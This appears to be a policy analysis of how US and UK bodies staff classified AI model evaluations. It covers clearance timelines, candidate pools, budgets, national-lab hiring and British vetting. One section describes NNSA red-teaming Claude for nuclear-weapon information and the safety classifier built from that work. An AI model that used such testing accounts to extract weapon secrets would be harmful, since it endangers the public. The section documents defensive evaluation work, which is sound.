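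The 20 days are an optimistic guess. Tech Force, a federal programme that brings in technologists for limited terms, launched in December 2025 and had onboarded only ten people by early June, according to Washington Technology. The June order directed OPM to expand the programme's cyber hiring within 60 days.

The table gives the date each person could start the work described. For a first-time Top Secret clearance, it uses the 146-day government projection, which leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, and the 243-day average for contractors' staff. For someone who already holds the clearance, it uses the earlier estimate of one to two months for a move from the Pentagon to CAISI.

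| Route | Person already chosen on 2 June | With 45 days of recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified work, after a 24-day preliminary determination | 26 June | 10 August |
| Cleared transfer, 30 days | 2 July | 16 August |
| Cleared transfer, 60 days | 1 August | 15 September |
| First clearance, 146 days | 26 October | 10 December |
| First clearance, 243 days | 31 January 2027 | 17 March 2027 |

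Only a cleared person whom the agency had already chosen could have arrived in time, and even that person would have arrived on the day of the deadline if the transfer was slow. Recruitment alone takes 45 of the 60 days. Even if the government could clear anyone in a week, a new tester would have had only about a week left to help build the test.

SCI approval or a polygraph would delay the first clearances, though most federal employees should wait less than the contractors' 243 days.

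To have a first-time applicant cleared by 1 August, an agency would have had to advertise the post on 22 January and start a 146-day clearance case on 8 March. A 243-day case would have had to start on 1 December 2025. The White House wrote the order largely in response to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills that the company unveiled in April 2026. Either way, the agencies would have had to begin before they knew about the model that made the test urgent, which is a good argument for keeping some cleared AI staff ready.

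Suppose the agency recruits a mixed team of two people who already hold TS/SCI and three who have never had a clearance. The three start on 10 August and build the unclassified part of the test. The cleared pair arrive by 15 September and take over the classified part. The first classified runs could then take place about six weeks after the deadline, compared with about nineteen weeks for a team of only first-time applicants. There is a 27% chance that at least one of the three falls into the slowest tenth of cases.

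The two cleared staff would have little slack. A 30-day window contains about 21 working days, which gives them about 42 person-days to test a model, read the failures and write up the result. If two companies submit models in the same week, each model gets about 21 person-days, or half that if one of the two staff resigns.

Each person goes through the long wait only once, so someone cleared in December can test every model that arrives from January. But some will not stay long, because CAISSI's cyber notice caps extensions at four years. A first-time hire who started on day 24 and got her clearance on day 146 would also spend a third of her trial year unable to do the classified part of the job.

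### A hundred qualified candidates

The schedule shows how long people would take to arrive, but not how many suitable people there are. The filter below gives a rough idea by starting with 100 people in the United States who have the technical skills for a CAISI post and removing those who fail each condition. Every percentage is a guess. Only the citizenship figures have some statistical support, from data on doctorates, but those data cover new graduates, and experienced researchers have had longer to naturalise.

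| Condition | Share who pass, low and high | Left, low | Left, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the skills | – | 100 | 100 |
| Are US citizens | 40%, 60% | 40 | 60 |
| Would accept the pay, place and terms | 15%, 40% | 6 | 24 |
| Pass the drug test and suitability check | 80%, 95% | 4.8 | 22.8 |
| **Then, if the post allows time to get TS/SCI:** can get it and will wait | 60%, 85% | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| **Or, if the post requires current TS/SCI:** already hold it | 5%, 20% | 0.2 | 4.6 |

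In the low case, about one in 400 qualified people would be a cleared applicant. In the high case, between four and five in every hundred would be, which is enough for CAISSI to fill a single post but not to replace staff regularly.

Requiring candidates to pass the vetting removes between 15% and 40% of the remaining pool, whereas requiring them to already hold the clearance removes between 80% and 95%. If CAISSI sponsored clearances for these posts, the pool would be about four times as large in the high case and twelve times as large in the low case. Sponsorship would add the months of waiting shown in the schedule.

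Pay and terms remove 60% to 85% of qualified citizens, more than the citizenship requirement removes in either case and far more than vetting does. If every qualified citizen were willing to work for CAISI, the final numbers would be 2.5 to 6.7 times higher.

These rankings depend heavily on the share of candidates who already hold clearances, which must vary widely between posts. Many people learn offensive cyber work at the NSA or in the military, so perhaps half of the qualified cyber candidates are cleared. Using 50% in the last row leaves between 2.4 and 11.4 people, and pay becomes a bigger obstacle than the requirement for a current clearance. For the chemical-biological lead, 5% could easily be too high.

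The conditions are also not independent. Someone with a current clearance probably already works for the government or a contractor, so a government salary and an in-person job may seem normal to them. Both would be a bigger change for a machine-learning engineer at a company. The filter therefore probably undercounts cleared applicants, but the corrected number would still be small.

### Whether clearances are the main constraint

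The statement in CAISI's job notices that NIST has a "severe shortage of candidates" is standard wording for direct-hire authority. It also appears in the notices for Applied Systems and Frontier Assessment, which do not require a clearance, so it is not evidence that clearances are causing a shortage.

CAISI's careers page is stronger evidence. On 30 September 2026, NIST listed all six CAISI teams as not hiring, including the cyber and chemical-biological teams. Some of the earlier posts may have been filled, or the people hired may have been waiting for paperwork, but a fully qualified citizen with a clearance had no advertised team to join that day. NIST does offer other ways in, such as guest research and work through non-profits, but these best suit unclassified projects.

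Money is the most obvious reason for a small staff. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If the average employee cost $220,000 in salary and benefits, which is a guess, the whole budget would pay for about 45 people and leave nothing for computing. The careers page lists seventeen tasks for CAISSI under the administration's AI Action Plan, or less than $600,000 per task.

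Vetting costs far less than salaries. Ten Top Secret investigations at the 2023 price would cost $54,100, or about 0.5% of one year's budget, while ten people at the top of the advertised salary range would cost nearly $2 million a year before benefits.

The salaries are good by federal standards. The chemical-biological post paid $121,785 to $197,200, and the AI research scientist post, advertised five months earlier, paid $120,579 to $195,200. The difference of about 1% looks like an annual pay rise, so NIST seems to have offered no extra money for a current TS/SCI clearance, even though contractors compete for people who hold one. Leading AI companies commonly pay experienced researchers several times as much, partly in shares, which an official who tests those companies' models may have to sell.

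Leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026, the White House asked the head of CAISI, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only a few days in the job, and some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over in an acting role, which he still held in November. These changes had nothing to do with clearances, but they may still put off people at AI companies, who have seen someone from their industry take the top job and lose it within a week.

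The chain of command is also changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the administration planned in October to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Associated Press reported in November that, according to two former officials, CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Applicants deciding whether to leave a company job cannot know whether a closer link to the president will lead to political interference with test results, as critics fear, or bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, as others think it could.

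NIST as a whole has also lost staff. In 2026, one of its laboratory directors said the agency had shed more than 700 positions since the president took office, CyberScoop reports. His information technology laboratory had lost about 89 people and had 289 left. CAISI reports separately to NIST's director, so these losses are not its own, but its staff would normally turn to such colleagues for help with measurement and security. The Associated Press confirms that people have left CAISI too, but doesn't give a number.

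The limits on publishing matter because the chance to do public research is part of what CAISSI offers academics. In June, officials including Cairncross told CAISSI to stop publishing reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to the Wall Street Journal story. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios asking them to let CAISSI keep working alongside the NSA and publish where possible. In November, the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

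The halt was not complete, and some unclassified work continues, partly through outside partners. CAISSI's home page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, a week after the first reports of the halt. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISSI to test how models handle requests with both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models on it.

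Money and politics limit staffing at CAISSI as a whole more than clearances do. Even if every citizen on its list of applicants had a TS/SCI clearance, the centre would still have a $10 million budget, an acting director, no advertised openings and only a consulting role in the classified cyber test. If Congress tripled the budget and left the clearance rules alone, CAISSI could quickly hire uncleared engineers for its unclassified evaluations and pay more to attract the few cleared people it needs. Clearances are the greater limit for the two specialist posts that require TS/SCI from the first day, and probably the decisive one for the chemical-biological lead.

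### The NSA's cleared staff

Someone could object that this matters little because the NSA already has what the order requires. Its staff hold clearances and work in accredited rooms, and many of them attack and defend networks. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, describes the agency's cyber talent as among the deepest in government. The NSA's AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations.

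For the cyber test, the objection is mostly right. The NSA could move people from other work on 2 June without a notice, an investigation or a transfer, so the first-time dates in the schedule need not have delayed the government. If the agencies missed the deadline, clearances were probably not the main reason. The other two lead agencies are less able to reassign staff this way, because CISA has lost about a third of its staff over the past year and the Treasury had done little AI work before 2026.

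Cleared hackers and other cleared staff whom an agency might borrow do not necessarily know how to test an AI model. The NSA surely employs some people who do, but it also wants them to use AI in its own operations. The June order gave these people more work but did not increase their number.

The NSA's expertise also covers only part of the problem. The test in the order covers cyber capabilities but not biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A cleared expert on network intrusion cannot judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work. The NSA can therefore help least with posts such as the chemical-biological lead, which is CAISSI's hardest to fill.

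Another difficulty is that the NSA would be judging products it wants to use. It has been trying Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. An agency with that mission might welcome a skill that a neutral tester would report as a danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related criticism that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. OpenAI and others have argued for a civilian evaluator instead.

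Using NSA staff can also move the clearance problem to the companies. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect, but warns that a developer's own staff may not learn the results if they lack clearances. Suppose the NSA finds that a model can break into a type of industrial controller. The engineers best able to train that skill out of the model may be Canadians or Indians in San Francisco, and the company might receive only a general warning to give them. A civilian centre that runs unclassified tests can show those engineers the test transcript.

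The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The federation acknowledges that another assessor would take extra time and money, and an unprepared one could easily use up most of a 30-day window. The centres it names are strong in cyber and computing, so the plan would help less with evaluating biological or nuclear risks. Kratsios suggested in mid-2025 that the Department of Energy, among other agencies, could evaluate those risks. The department's laboratories have their own weapons scientists and classified computers.

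## Staffing classified AI work at the national laboratories

Unlike CAISSI, the Department of Energy has a large cleared workforce for testing AI on nuclear subjects, including physicists who already know the secret answers. Many of these people work at the three laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the country's weapons. The laboratories still need AI specialists, and they have to compete with the same companies as CAISSI to hire them.

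### What Q and L clearances open

The Department of Energy has its own clearances because the Atomic Energy Act put Restricted Data under separate rules. ClearanceJobs' *The FOIA Process Demystified* (2023) traces the name of the department's Q clearance to an early Personnel Security Questionnaire. When the government later wanted agencies to accept each other's clearances, it kept the different names and aligned the background investigations.

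The Department of Energy (2020) sorts classified information by category as well as by level. One category is Restricted Data, and another is Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name and mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, such as their numbers and locations. All other classified material is called national security information. The table shows the highest level that the holder of each clearance can normally see.

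| | L | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rough equivalent elsewhere | Secret | Top Secret |
| Restricted Data | Confidential | Top Secret |
| Formerly Restricted Data | Secret | Top Secret |
| National security information | Secret | Top Secret |

The equivalence is only rough because an L clearance does not give access to Secret Restricted Data. Much weapon-design information is classified at that level, so someone who grades a model's answers about it needs a Q. Even a Q is not enough for the most sensitive design information, which the department divides into "Sigma" categories that require further approval.

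Many people with these clearances are not scientists. Under the Department of Energy's *Personnel Security*, a clearance can also cover access to special nuclear material, so some guards and technicians need one.

DCSA investigates applicants, and the Energy Department's own security offices decide whether to grant the clearance. NNSA's *Defense Nuclear Security* also requires a negative drug test within 60 days of the applicant signing the questionnaire. Disputed cases go to one of the department's administrative judges. In *Personnel Security Hearing*, Harmonick (2026) decided a case on 1 May, more than eight months after it was filed on 20 August 2025.

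### How long the department takes

Q clearances took about five to six months on average in 2025. The table gives average days from start to finish. The fiscal 2024 and monthly 2025 figures cover the fastest 90% of cases, but the 2018 figures may use a different measure.

| | Q | L |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 385 | 177 |
| Fiscal 2024, quarterly averages | 144–174 | 82–98 |
| January–March 2025 | – | 96 |
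| 2025, examples of monthly averages | 153, 187 | 93, 110 |

The 2018 figures come from ClearanceJobs (2018), the fiscal 2024 figures from Hakamaa, and the early 2025 figure from ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025). The monthly averages come from slides the department showed at the March 2026 NISPPAC meeting.

Contractors' staff on Defense Department work waited longer. DCSA's slides for the same NISPPAC meeting cover late 2024 through 2025 and include quarterly averages of 239 to 293 days for Top Secret clearances. One likely reason is that the Energy Department adjudicates its own applicants' cases, so they don't join DCSA's queue for adjudication. In early 2018, the investigation for a Q clearance took 344 days on average, but the department's decision took only 24.

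The wait has probably shortened since then. DCSA's fastest 90% of Top Secret-level investigations averaged 67 days in April to June 2026. If the department still takes 41 days for initiation and adjudication, as it did in 2018, a Q clearance now takes about 108 days. The same calculation for July to September 2025 gives 198 days, slightly more than either monthly figure in the table, so the estimate is unlikely to be much too low.

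The slides count decisions, not pending cases, so they do not show the size of any backlog. In 2025 the department decided 9,265 first-time Q cases for contractors' staff and 2,093 L cases. It made 1,323 of the Q decisions in December, almost twice as many as in November. The slides give no reason for the jump, but cases may have piled up during that autumn's government shutdown.

Slow reinvestigations have little bearing on staffing, although they took an average of 239 days at Q level in early 2025. The department now reinvestigates someone only if it cannot resolve an alert from continuous vetting or an issue the person reported, so the average covers mostly difficult cases. Reinvestigation decisions at Q level fell from 307 in January to March 2025 to 44 in October to December.

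### Testing Claude for nuclear risks

The best-documented classified AI evaluation began in April 2024, when NNSA started testing Anthropic's models. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the testers started with Claude 3 Sonnet and later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment.

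The testers tried to get the model to reveal information that could help someone build a weapon, a practice called red teaming. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how a year of this work led to a product that the company could use:

1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment.
2. They wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.
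3. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, software that labels conversations as they happen.
4. The company generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples that NNSA supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results.
5. NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

The NNSA testers must have held clearances, and anyone who compared Claude's answers with weapon-design secrets would have needed a Q clearance. Anthropic does not mention whether any of its own staff had one, only that NNSA prepared the list at a classification level Anthropic's team could see. The list was probably unclassified, since Anthropic planned to share its approach with other companies through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

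NNSA's cleared staff did the testing, and Anthropic built the classifier. Using artificial prompts protected the privacy of Anthropic's users, because NNSA did not have to read real conversations. The weakness of this arrangement was that NNSA could not list topics that were too secret to name, so Anthropic's engineers could not deliberately train the classifier to catch them.

Anthropic published the classifier's scores in August 2025. It caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures make it possible to work out the mix. Since all the mistakes were missed dangerous prompts, the dangerous share of the test was

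(1 − 0.962) ÷ (1 − 0.948) = 0.73.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300 prompts, so about 220 were dangerous and only about 80 were harmless. The classifier missed about 11 of the dangerous ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 50 harmless conversations would have a 20% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. The perfect score on harmless prompts is therefore weak evidence about how often the classifier would raise false alarms among millions of users.

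The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic. It flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second system identified as harmless after reviewing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. Catching them is more convincing evidence than the artificial test, though Anthropic gives no count.

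Anthropic's account includes no scores from the red teaming. It reports how well the classifier detects dangerous questions, but not whether Claude could have answered them. Although some of this secrecy is unavoidable, it prevents outside researchers from checking whether NNSA's testers knew how to get the best performance out of a language model.

Sixteen months passed between the start of testing and the announcement of the classifier, and by then Anthropic had released several models newer than the ones first tested. The year of testing and the repeated exchanges between Anthropic and NNSA account for most of that time. A shortage of clearances is unlikely to explain the delay, because NNSA already had cleared staff.

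### Weapons laboratories and open-science laboratories

The department's 17 laboratories differ in how much classified work they do. At Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, weapons work is the main mission, and most permanent technical posts probably require a Q or L clearance. Argonne mostly does open science and needs clearances for a small part of its work. Berkeley does no classified research, so its scientists do not need clearances for their work there.

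Contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories, including all five of these, so their scientists are not federal employees and the ban on paying certain non-citizens federal salaries does not apply to them. Berkeley can hire an Indian machine-learning researcher on a work visa, which CAISSI cannot do. The weapons laboratories can hire one too, often as a postdoc, but only for unclassified work, since a Q clearance requires US citizenship.

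The figures for Chinese nationals give some idea of how many foreigners the laboratories employ. Republican senators Mike Lee and Tom Cotton cite departmental data for fiscal 2025 in a letter reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*. The data show about 2,100 Chinese nationals in formal employment, 1,300 on long research assignments and 1,900 on short visits.

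If almost all the Chinese employees worked outside the weapons laboratories, and the other 14 laboratories have roughly 40,000 staff, about one in 20 people there was a Chinese national. The share would be higher among researchers, perhaps one in ten. These figures exclude people from other foreign countries. They are rough estimates, and the share surely varies between laboratories.

New staff at the weapons laboratories commonly do unclassified work until their clearance arrives. Livermore and Sandia share an open campus in California for research that does not require a clearance. Waiting is easier for an AI engineer than for a weapon designer, who can do little of the job without a clearance. Most machine-learning methods are public, so the engineer can spend four months building test software on an ordinary network.

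The department also recruits differently from CAISSI. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* says that its job notices may not require applicants to already hold a clearance and must state that the person selected will undergo an investigation. Under that rule, CAISSI's chemical-biological post would have been open to any citizen with the right skills who could pass the vetting. The Energy Department has to wait for more of its recruits to be cleared, but it adds to the supply of cleared specialists instead of drawing on other agencies' staff.

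### The ban on nationals of four countries

Until 2025, a citizen of China or Russia could enter non-public parts of a weapons laboratory after a background review. As Ambrose explains, Congress used the defence act for fiscal 2025 to bar citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from those areas starting 15 April 2025, with an exception for permanent residents of the United States.

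The fiscal 2026 defence act re-enacted the four-country ban in December 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported new restrictions on people from these countries, but the ban was already eight months old. The current text, *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* in the U.S. Code, also covers weapons factories and sites that support naval nuclear propulsion.

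The energy secretary can waive the ban for one person by certifying to Congress, at least 30 days beforehand, that:

- admitting the person serves national security;
- the person will see no classified information or Restricted Data;
- the department has consulted other relevant agencies about the risks;
- the background review found no undisclosed link to the military or intelligence services of the four countries.

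The ban applies only to facilities that directly support NNSA's mission, so a laboratory can still admit a Chinese astronomer to a building unrelated to it. Citizens of other countries on the department's "sensitive" list, which has included South Korea since 2025, need only the background review. Congress has urged officials to finish each review within 15 days.

Some members of Congress want to go much further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025*, or GATE Act, would cover every national laboratory and add Cuba to the list of countries. It would also end remote access, because it would apply to laboratory information and technology as well as buildings. CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit National Laboratories from admitting certain foreign nationals* summarises a Senate version that would remove people who already have access,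 except permanent residents.

Lee and Cotton complained in June 2026 that Democrats were blocking the bill in committee. In August, the Washington Free Beacon reported on the text of a bill covering the same five countries and all 17 laboratories, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (*СМИ*, 2026).

The present ban changes little for classified AI testing, because citizens of these countries could not get a clearance anyway. It mainly affects the unclassified work. A Chinese postdoc at Livermore who used harmless questions to build software for NNSA's tests would now need a waiver or a green card. The GATE Act would create the same problem at Argonne and Berkeley, where many more citizens of these countries work.

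### Recruitment by China and the objections to a wider ban

Supporters of a wider ban point to the later work of former laboratory scientists. In 2022 Strider Technologies, a company that sells intelligence on such risks, identified 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and moved to China between 1987 and 2021. Some later worked on hypersonic missiles, warheads that penetrate deep into the ground, and quieter submarines. Fifteen of the 162 had been permanent staff at Los Alamos. Chinese government talent programmes recruited 13 of them, and at least one of the 15 had held a Q clearance.

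The report is good evidence that China deliberately recruited from the laboratory, but weaker evidence that these people took secrets with them, since most of the 162 were postdocs or visitors and would have done unclassified work. They took home skills and contacts, which can also help a weapons programme. An average of about five people a year over 34 years is not many for a laboratory with thousands of staff, but a few experts in the right field can matter a great deal.

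A ban based on nationality would exclude some of the postdocs but no one with a Q clearance, since Q holders must be US citizens. It also wouldn't stop an employee from hiding an approach by a foreign government. In 2020 Turab Lookman, a former Los Alamos physicist, pleaded guilty to lying to a counterintelligence officer about his dealings with China's Thousand Talents programme. Reporting rules and continuous vetting are better suited to such cases.

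The AI race has intensified these arguments. In January 2026, eleven senators asked the energy secretary to bar all Chinese citizens from the laboratories, according to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*. They argued that the department could not properly vet so many people, and that their presence undermined the Genesis Mission, a presidential programme to speed up AI development. The article also reports that about 3,200 Chinese nationals "received clearance" to work at the laboratories in fiscal 2024. "Clearance" here must mean permission to enter a site or use its facilities, since Chinese nationals could not hold security clearances.

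The Biden administration opposed the original ban, arguing that the laboratories already screened visitors for threats, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors* (2024). That argument depends on how good the screening is, and it is more convincing for a Chinese materials scientist with ten years of American records than for someone who arrived last month from a university with hidden military links.

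A wider ban would do larger and more immediate harm to the open laboratories. They could lose up to 2,100 employees, many of them in specialities where Americans are scarce, and some would presumably take their skills to China. Ambrose reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2024 bill, which proposed a ban at all the laboratories, also acknowledged the value of international scientific cooperation. Limiting the ban to NNSA facilities, as is done now, seems sensible for AI work because it protects the places where people handle weapon secrets and leaves the open laboratories free to hire.

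### Whether cleared scientists make up for missing AI specialists

The national laboratories largely have the staff they need to test AI models for nuclear risks. Suppose a test needs six weapons physicists and two engineers who understand language models. A weapons laboratory already has the physicists. It could hire two American engineers and give them unclassified work until they were cleared, which would take about four months if their cases were typical. CAISSI would have the engineers but not the physicists, and it could not train six weapons physicists even in four years.

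The weapons laboratories also have accredited rooms and classified supercomputers for the work. Contractors' representatives told NISPPAC in March 2026 that accrediting a secure facility was taking 12 to 18 months, far longer than a Q clearance. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that scientists from all three weapons laboratories can use.

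The number of people moving through the clearance system also helps the laboratories. If one in 200 of the 9,265 first-time Q decisions in 2025 concerned an AI specialist, that would be about 46 people, as many as CAISSI's entire budget could employ. The true share is unknown, and the total includes people at weapons factories and others who will never test a model. But the laboratories plausibly clear more AI specialists in a year than CAISSI has staff.

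Keeping those specialists is harder. The laboratories have more flexibility over pay than federal agencies, but they can't pay nearly as much as leading AI companies, and Los Alamos is a small town in the mountains of New Mexico. The laboratories also need the same engineers to build AI for science under the Genesis Mission and to work on weapons programmes. A physicist with a Q clearance who learns to use a language model can fill part of the gap, but the laboratories still need some people who have spent years working with these systems.

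The advantage is smaller in other fields. Sandia has strong cyber specialists and Livermore has biologists who work on biological threats, but cleared experts at the NSA and elsewhere can do some of the same tests. Alignment and interpretability research mostly needs no clearance. Argonne or Berkeley would suit it better than a weapons laboratory because either can hire a researcher from Toronto or Bangalore and put them to work on the main project in their first week.

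## How the UK institute is staffed under a different vetting system

Although UK AISI is part of a government department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, it can hire a researcher from Toronto or Bangalore, which CAISI can't do. But Britain is much stricter about its highest clearances, and a foreigner may have to live there for ten years before getting one.

### The British levels

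Britain classifies information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, and most government work is OFFICIAL. Anyone who will have access to government assets first goes through the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), in which the employer checks identity, the right to work, recent jobs and unspent criminal convictions. The government's guide to clearance levels, *National security vetting*, treats this as pre-employment screening, not a formal clearance.

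The formal levels are the Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), the Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). A central body, UK Security Vetting (UKSV), carries out most of the checks. The residence periods in the table are those AISI gives applicants. The times are UKSV's targets for 85% of routine cases, from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023).

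| Level | What it opens | Usual UK residence | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS | OFFICIAL material and, exceptionally, supervised access to SECRET | No set period | None, as the employer does it |
| CTC | Posts close to people, places or information at risk from terrorists | 2 years or more | 25 days |
| SC | Regular access to SECRET, occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | 2 years or more | 25 days |
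| DV | Regular access to TOP SECRET, and any TOP SECRET codeword material | 10 years or more | 95 days |

SC roughly matches an American Secret clearance. DV is closer to TS/SCI than to plain Top Secret, because it also covers codeword material, the British counterpart of compartments. An SC applicant fills in a questionnaire, and officials check criminal, credit and Security Service (MI5) records, usually without an interview. For DV, an officer also reviews the applicant's finances and interviews both the referees and the applicant, whose interview can take several hours.

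Under the *UK Government Baseline Personnel Security Standard* (2024), employers must confirm a candidate's identity and right to work before applying for vetting, but they can check job history and convictions while vetting is under way.

### Nationality and residence

The residence periods exist because UKSV needs British records to check, so they apply to British citizens too. A Briton who has spent the past eight years at a laboratory in California meets any nationality condition for a DV post but not the usual residence period. A French citizen who has lived in London for twelve years meets the residence period but would fail a requirement of British citizenship. The American system screens first for citizenship.

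Neither period is absolute. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) gives a range of 3 to 10 years depending on the level, and states that a lack of UK residence is not necessarily a bar. Officials have to consider whether what they can check gives enough assurance. AISI's figure of two years for CTC and SC is more recent and slightly more generous. Someone a few months short might still succeed, particularly if they came from a country whose records British officials can easily obtain.

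### What AISI's posts require

AISI's *Careers* page gives different nationality rules for technical and non-technical posts. In late November 2026 it stated that AISI could hire people of "almost all nationalities" for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain (permanent residence) or settled status under the scheme for EU citizens. Not every post requires national security vetting, so applicants have to check each job notice.

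Many notices for technical jobs require little vetting. *Expression of Interest*, a general call for AISI's cyber and autonomous systems team, requires only BPSS before appointment, though AISI strongly prefers people eligible for CTC and some posts need a higher clearance. The notice appears to be old, since its privacy wording uses a department's former name. An AI Security Institute notice for research on the risks of AI agents also lists eligibility for a clearance as a preference.

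AISI is usually open to foreign applicants, but for the chemical-biological post in its *Research Scientist* notice, it can accept only people able to meet the DV criteria, which it describes as "largely restricted to UK nationals". "Largely" leaves some room for an exception, but a foreign applicant would be unwise to rely on it.

That post resembles CAISSI's chemical-biological lead, except that CAISSI required applicants to hold TS/SCI already, whereas AISI asks them to be able to get DV. Under the Cabinet Office rules, British employers should not expect applicants to have a clearance already, except for urgent short-term posts. A British biologist who had tested models at an AI company for three years could therefore apply to AISI without ever having worked on anything secret. Departments may also appoint someone conditionally, after a risk assessment, while the vetting continues.

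### Three applicants

Suppose three researchers with the right technical skills apply on 1 December 2026. The first is French and moved to London exactly five years earlier, after free movement from the EU had ended. The second is an American who has just arrived. The third is an Indian citizen who has worked in Manchester for three years on a skilled-worker visa. None has a clearance. The table gives the earliest likely dates, assuming suitable posts are open.

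| Post | French researcher | American | Indian researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, technical, baseline check only | Now | Now | Now |
| AISI, non-technical | Once she has permanent residence | Once he has permanent residence | Now |
| AISI, technical, SC | Now | December 2028 | Now |
| AISI, technical, DV | December 2031, if British by then | December 2036, if British by then | December 2033, if British by then |
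| CAISSI, no clearance required | About 2035 | Now | About 2046 |
| CAISSI, current TS/SCI required | Only after another job has provided the clearance | Only after another job has provided the clearance | Only after another job has provided the clearance |

The CAISSI dates for the French and Indian researchers assume that they move to the United States now and follow the ordinary employment-based route to citizenship. On the faster route for outstanding researchers, the dates would be about 2033 and 2037. The American can apply to CAISSI as soon as one of its teams is hiring. For its cyber-offence or chemical-biological post, he would first have to get a clearance through another employer, with the usual wait.

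All three could start unclassified work at AISI once the baseline checks and any visa paperwork were finished. The American might have to provide a police certificate from home, because employers look closely at anyone who has spent six months or more abroad in the past three years. The other two could expect a decision for the SC post in about a month if UKSV met its target.

The Indian researcher has the widest choice of jobs at AISI because his Commonwealth citizenship also lets him take policy or operations jobs. The French researcher has lived in Britain longer but would need permanent residence to take one of those jobs. Skilled workers have normally qualified for permanent residence after five years, so she may already be able to apply for it.

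The ten years of residence for DV would normally take longer than getting a British passport. The usual wait for permanent residence is five years, and a migrant can become a citizen after six or seven. In November 2025 the government proposed raising the usual wait to ten years, with shorter periods for high earners and some others. A researcher who had to wait the full ten would complete the residence period for DV before becoming British. The Indian researcher would also have to give up his Indian citizenship, which he might not want to do for one job.

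AISI could be a useful first employer for the American, but the job might complicate a later move to CAISI. Because AISI is part of a foreign government, an American adjudicator would probably ask about it, though declared work for a close ally is unlikely to ruin his application.

### How long British vetting takes

UKSV's vetting was severely delayed in 2022. It was supposed to finish 85% of DV cases within 95 days, but in April it finished only 7% in that time. Its lowest figure for CTC and SC cases combined came in September, when it finished 15% within 25 days. The National Audit Office found that UKSV had received an average of 17,900 DV requests and 164,700 CTC and SC requests a year since 2018–19. From January 2022 it also had to process a new type of check for aviation workers, with more than 100,000 of these by September. The National Audit Office warned that the delays could leave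 departments unable to make progress on national security work.

The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis has since reported a recovery. In *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, Jarvis (2025) said that a stabilisation programme had reached its last milestone on 1 April 2024 and that UKSV was meeting all its targets. This is plausible but hard to verify. An MP asked what share of DV cases had met the 95-day limit in each of the past six months. In *Government Departments*, Jarvis (2025) replied only that UKSV was meeting its targets, which it regularly reviews with its customers. UKSV could therefore be meeting an easier target than the one the auditors used.

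When asked for the longest recent waits, Jarvis (2026), in *Defence*, said the government does not disclose detailed performance data because doing so could prejudice national security. This argument seems weak, because the United States publishes average times for its clearances every quarter and Britain's own auditors published monthly figures in 2023. Without this data, applicants to an institute like AISI can't find out how long they are likely to wait. The official applicants' guide, *DV*, gives no typical time either, and advises people not to resign from their jobs until they have a decision.

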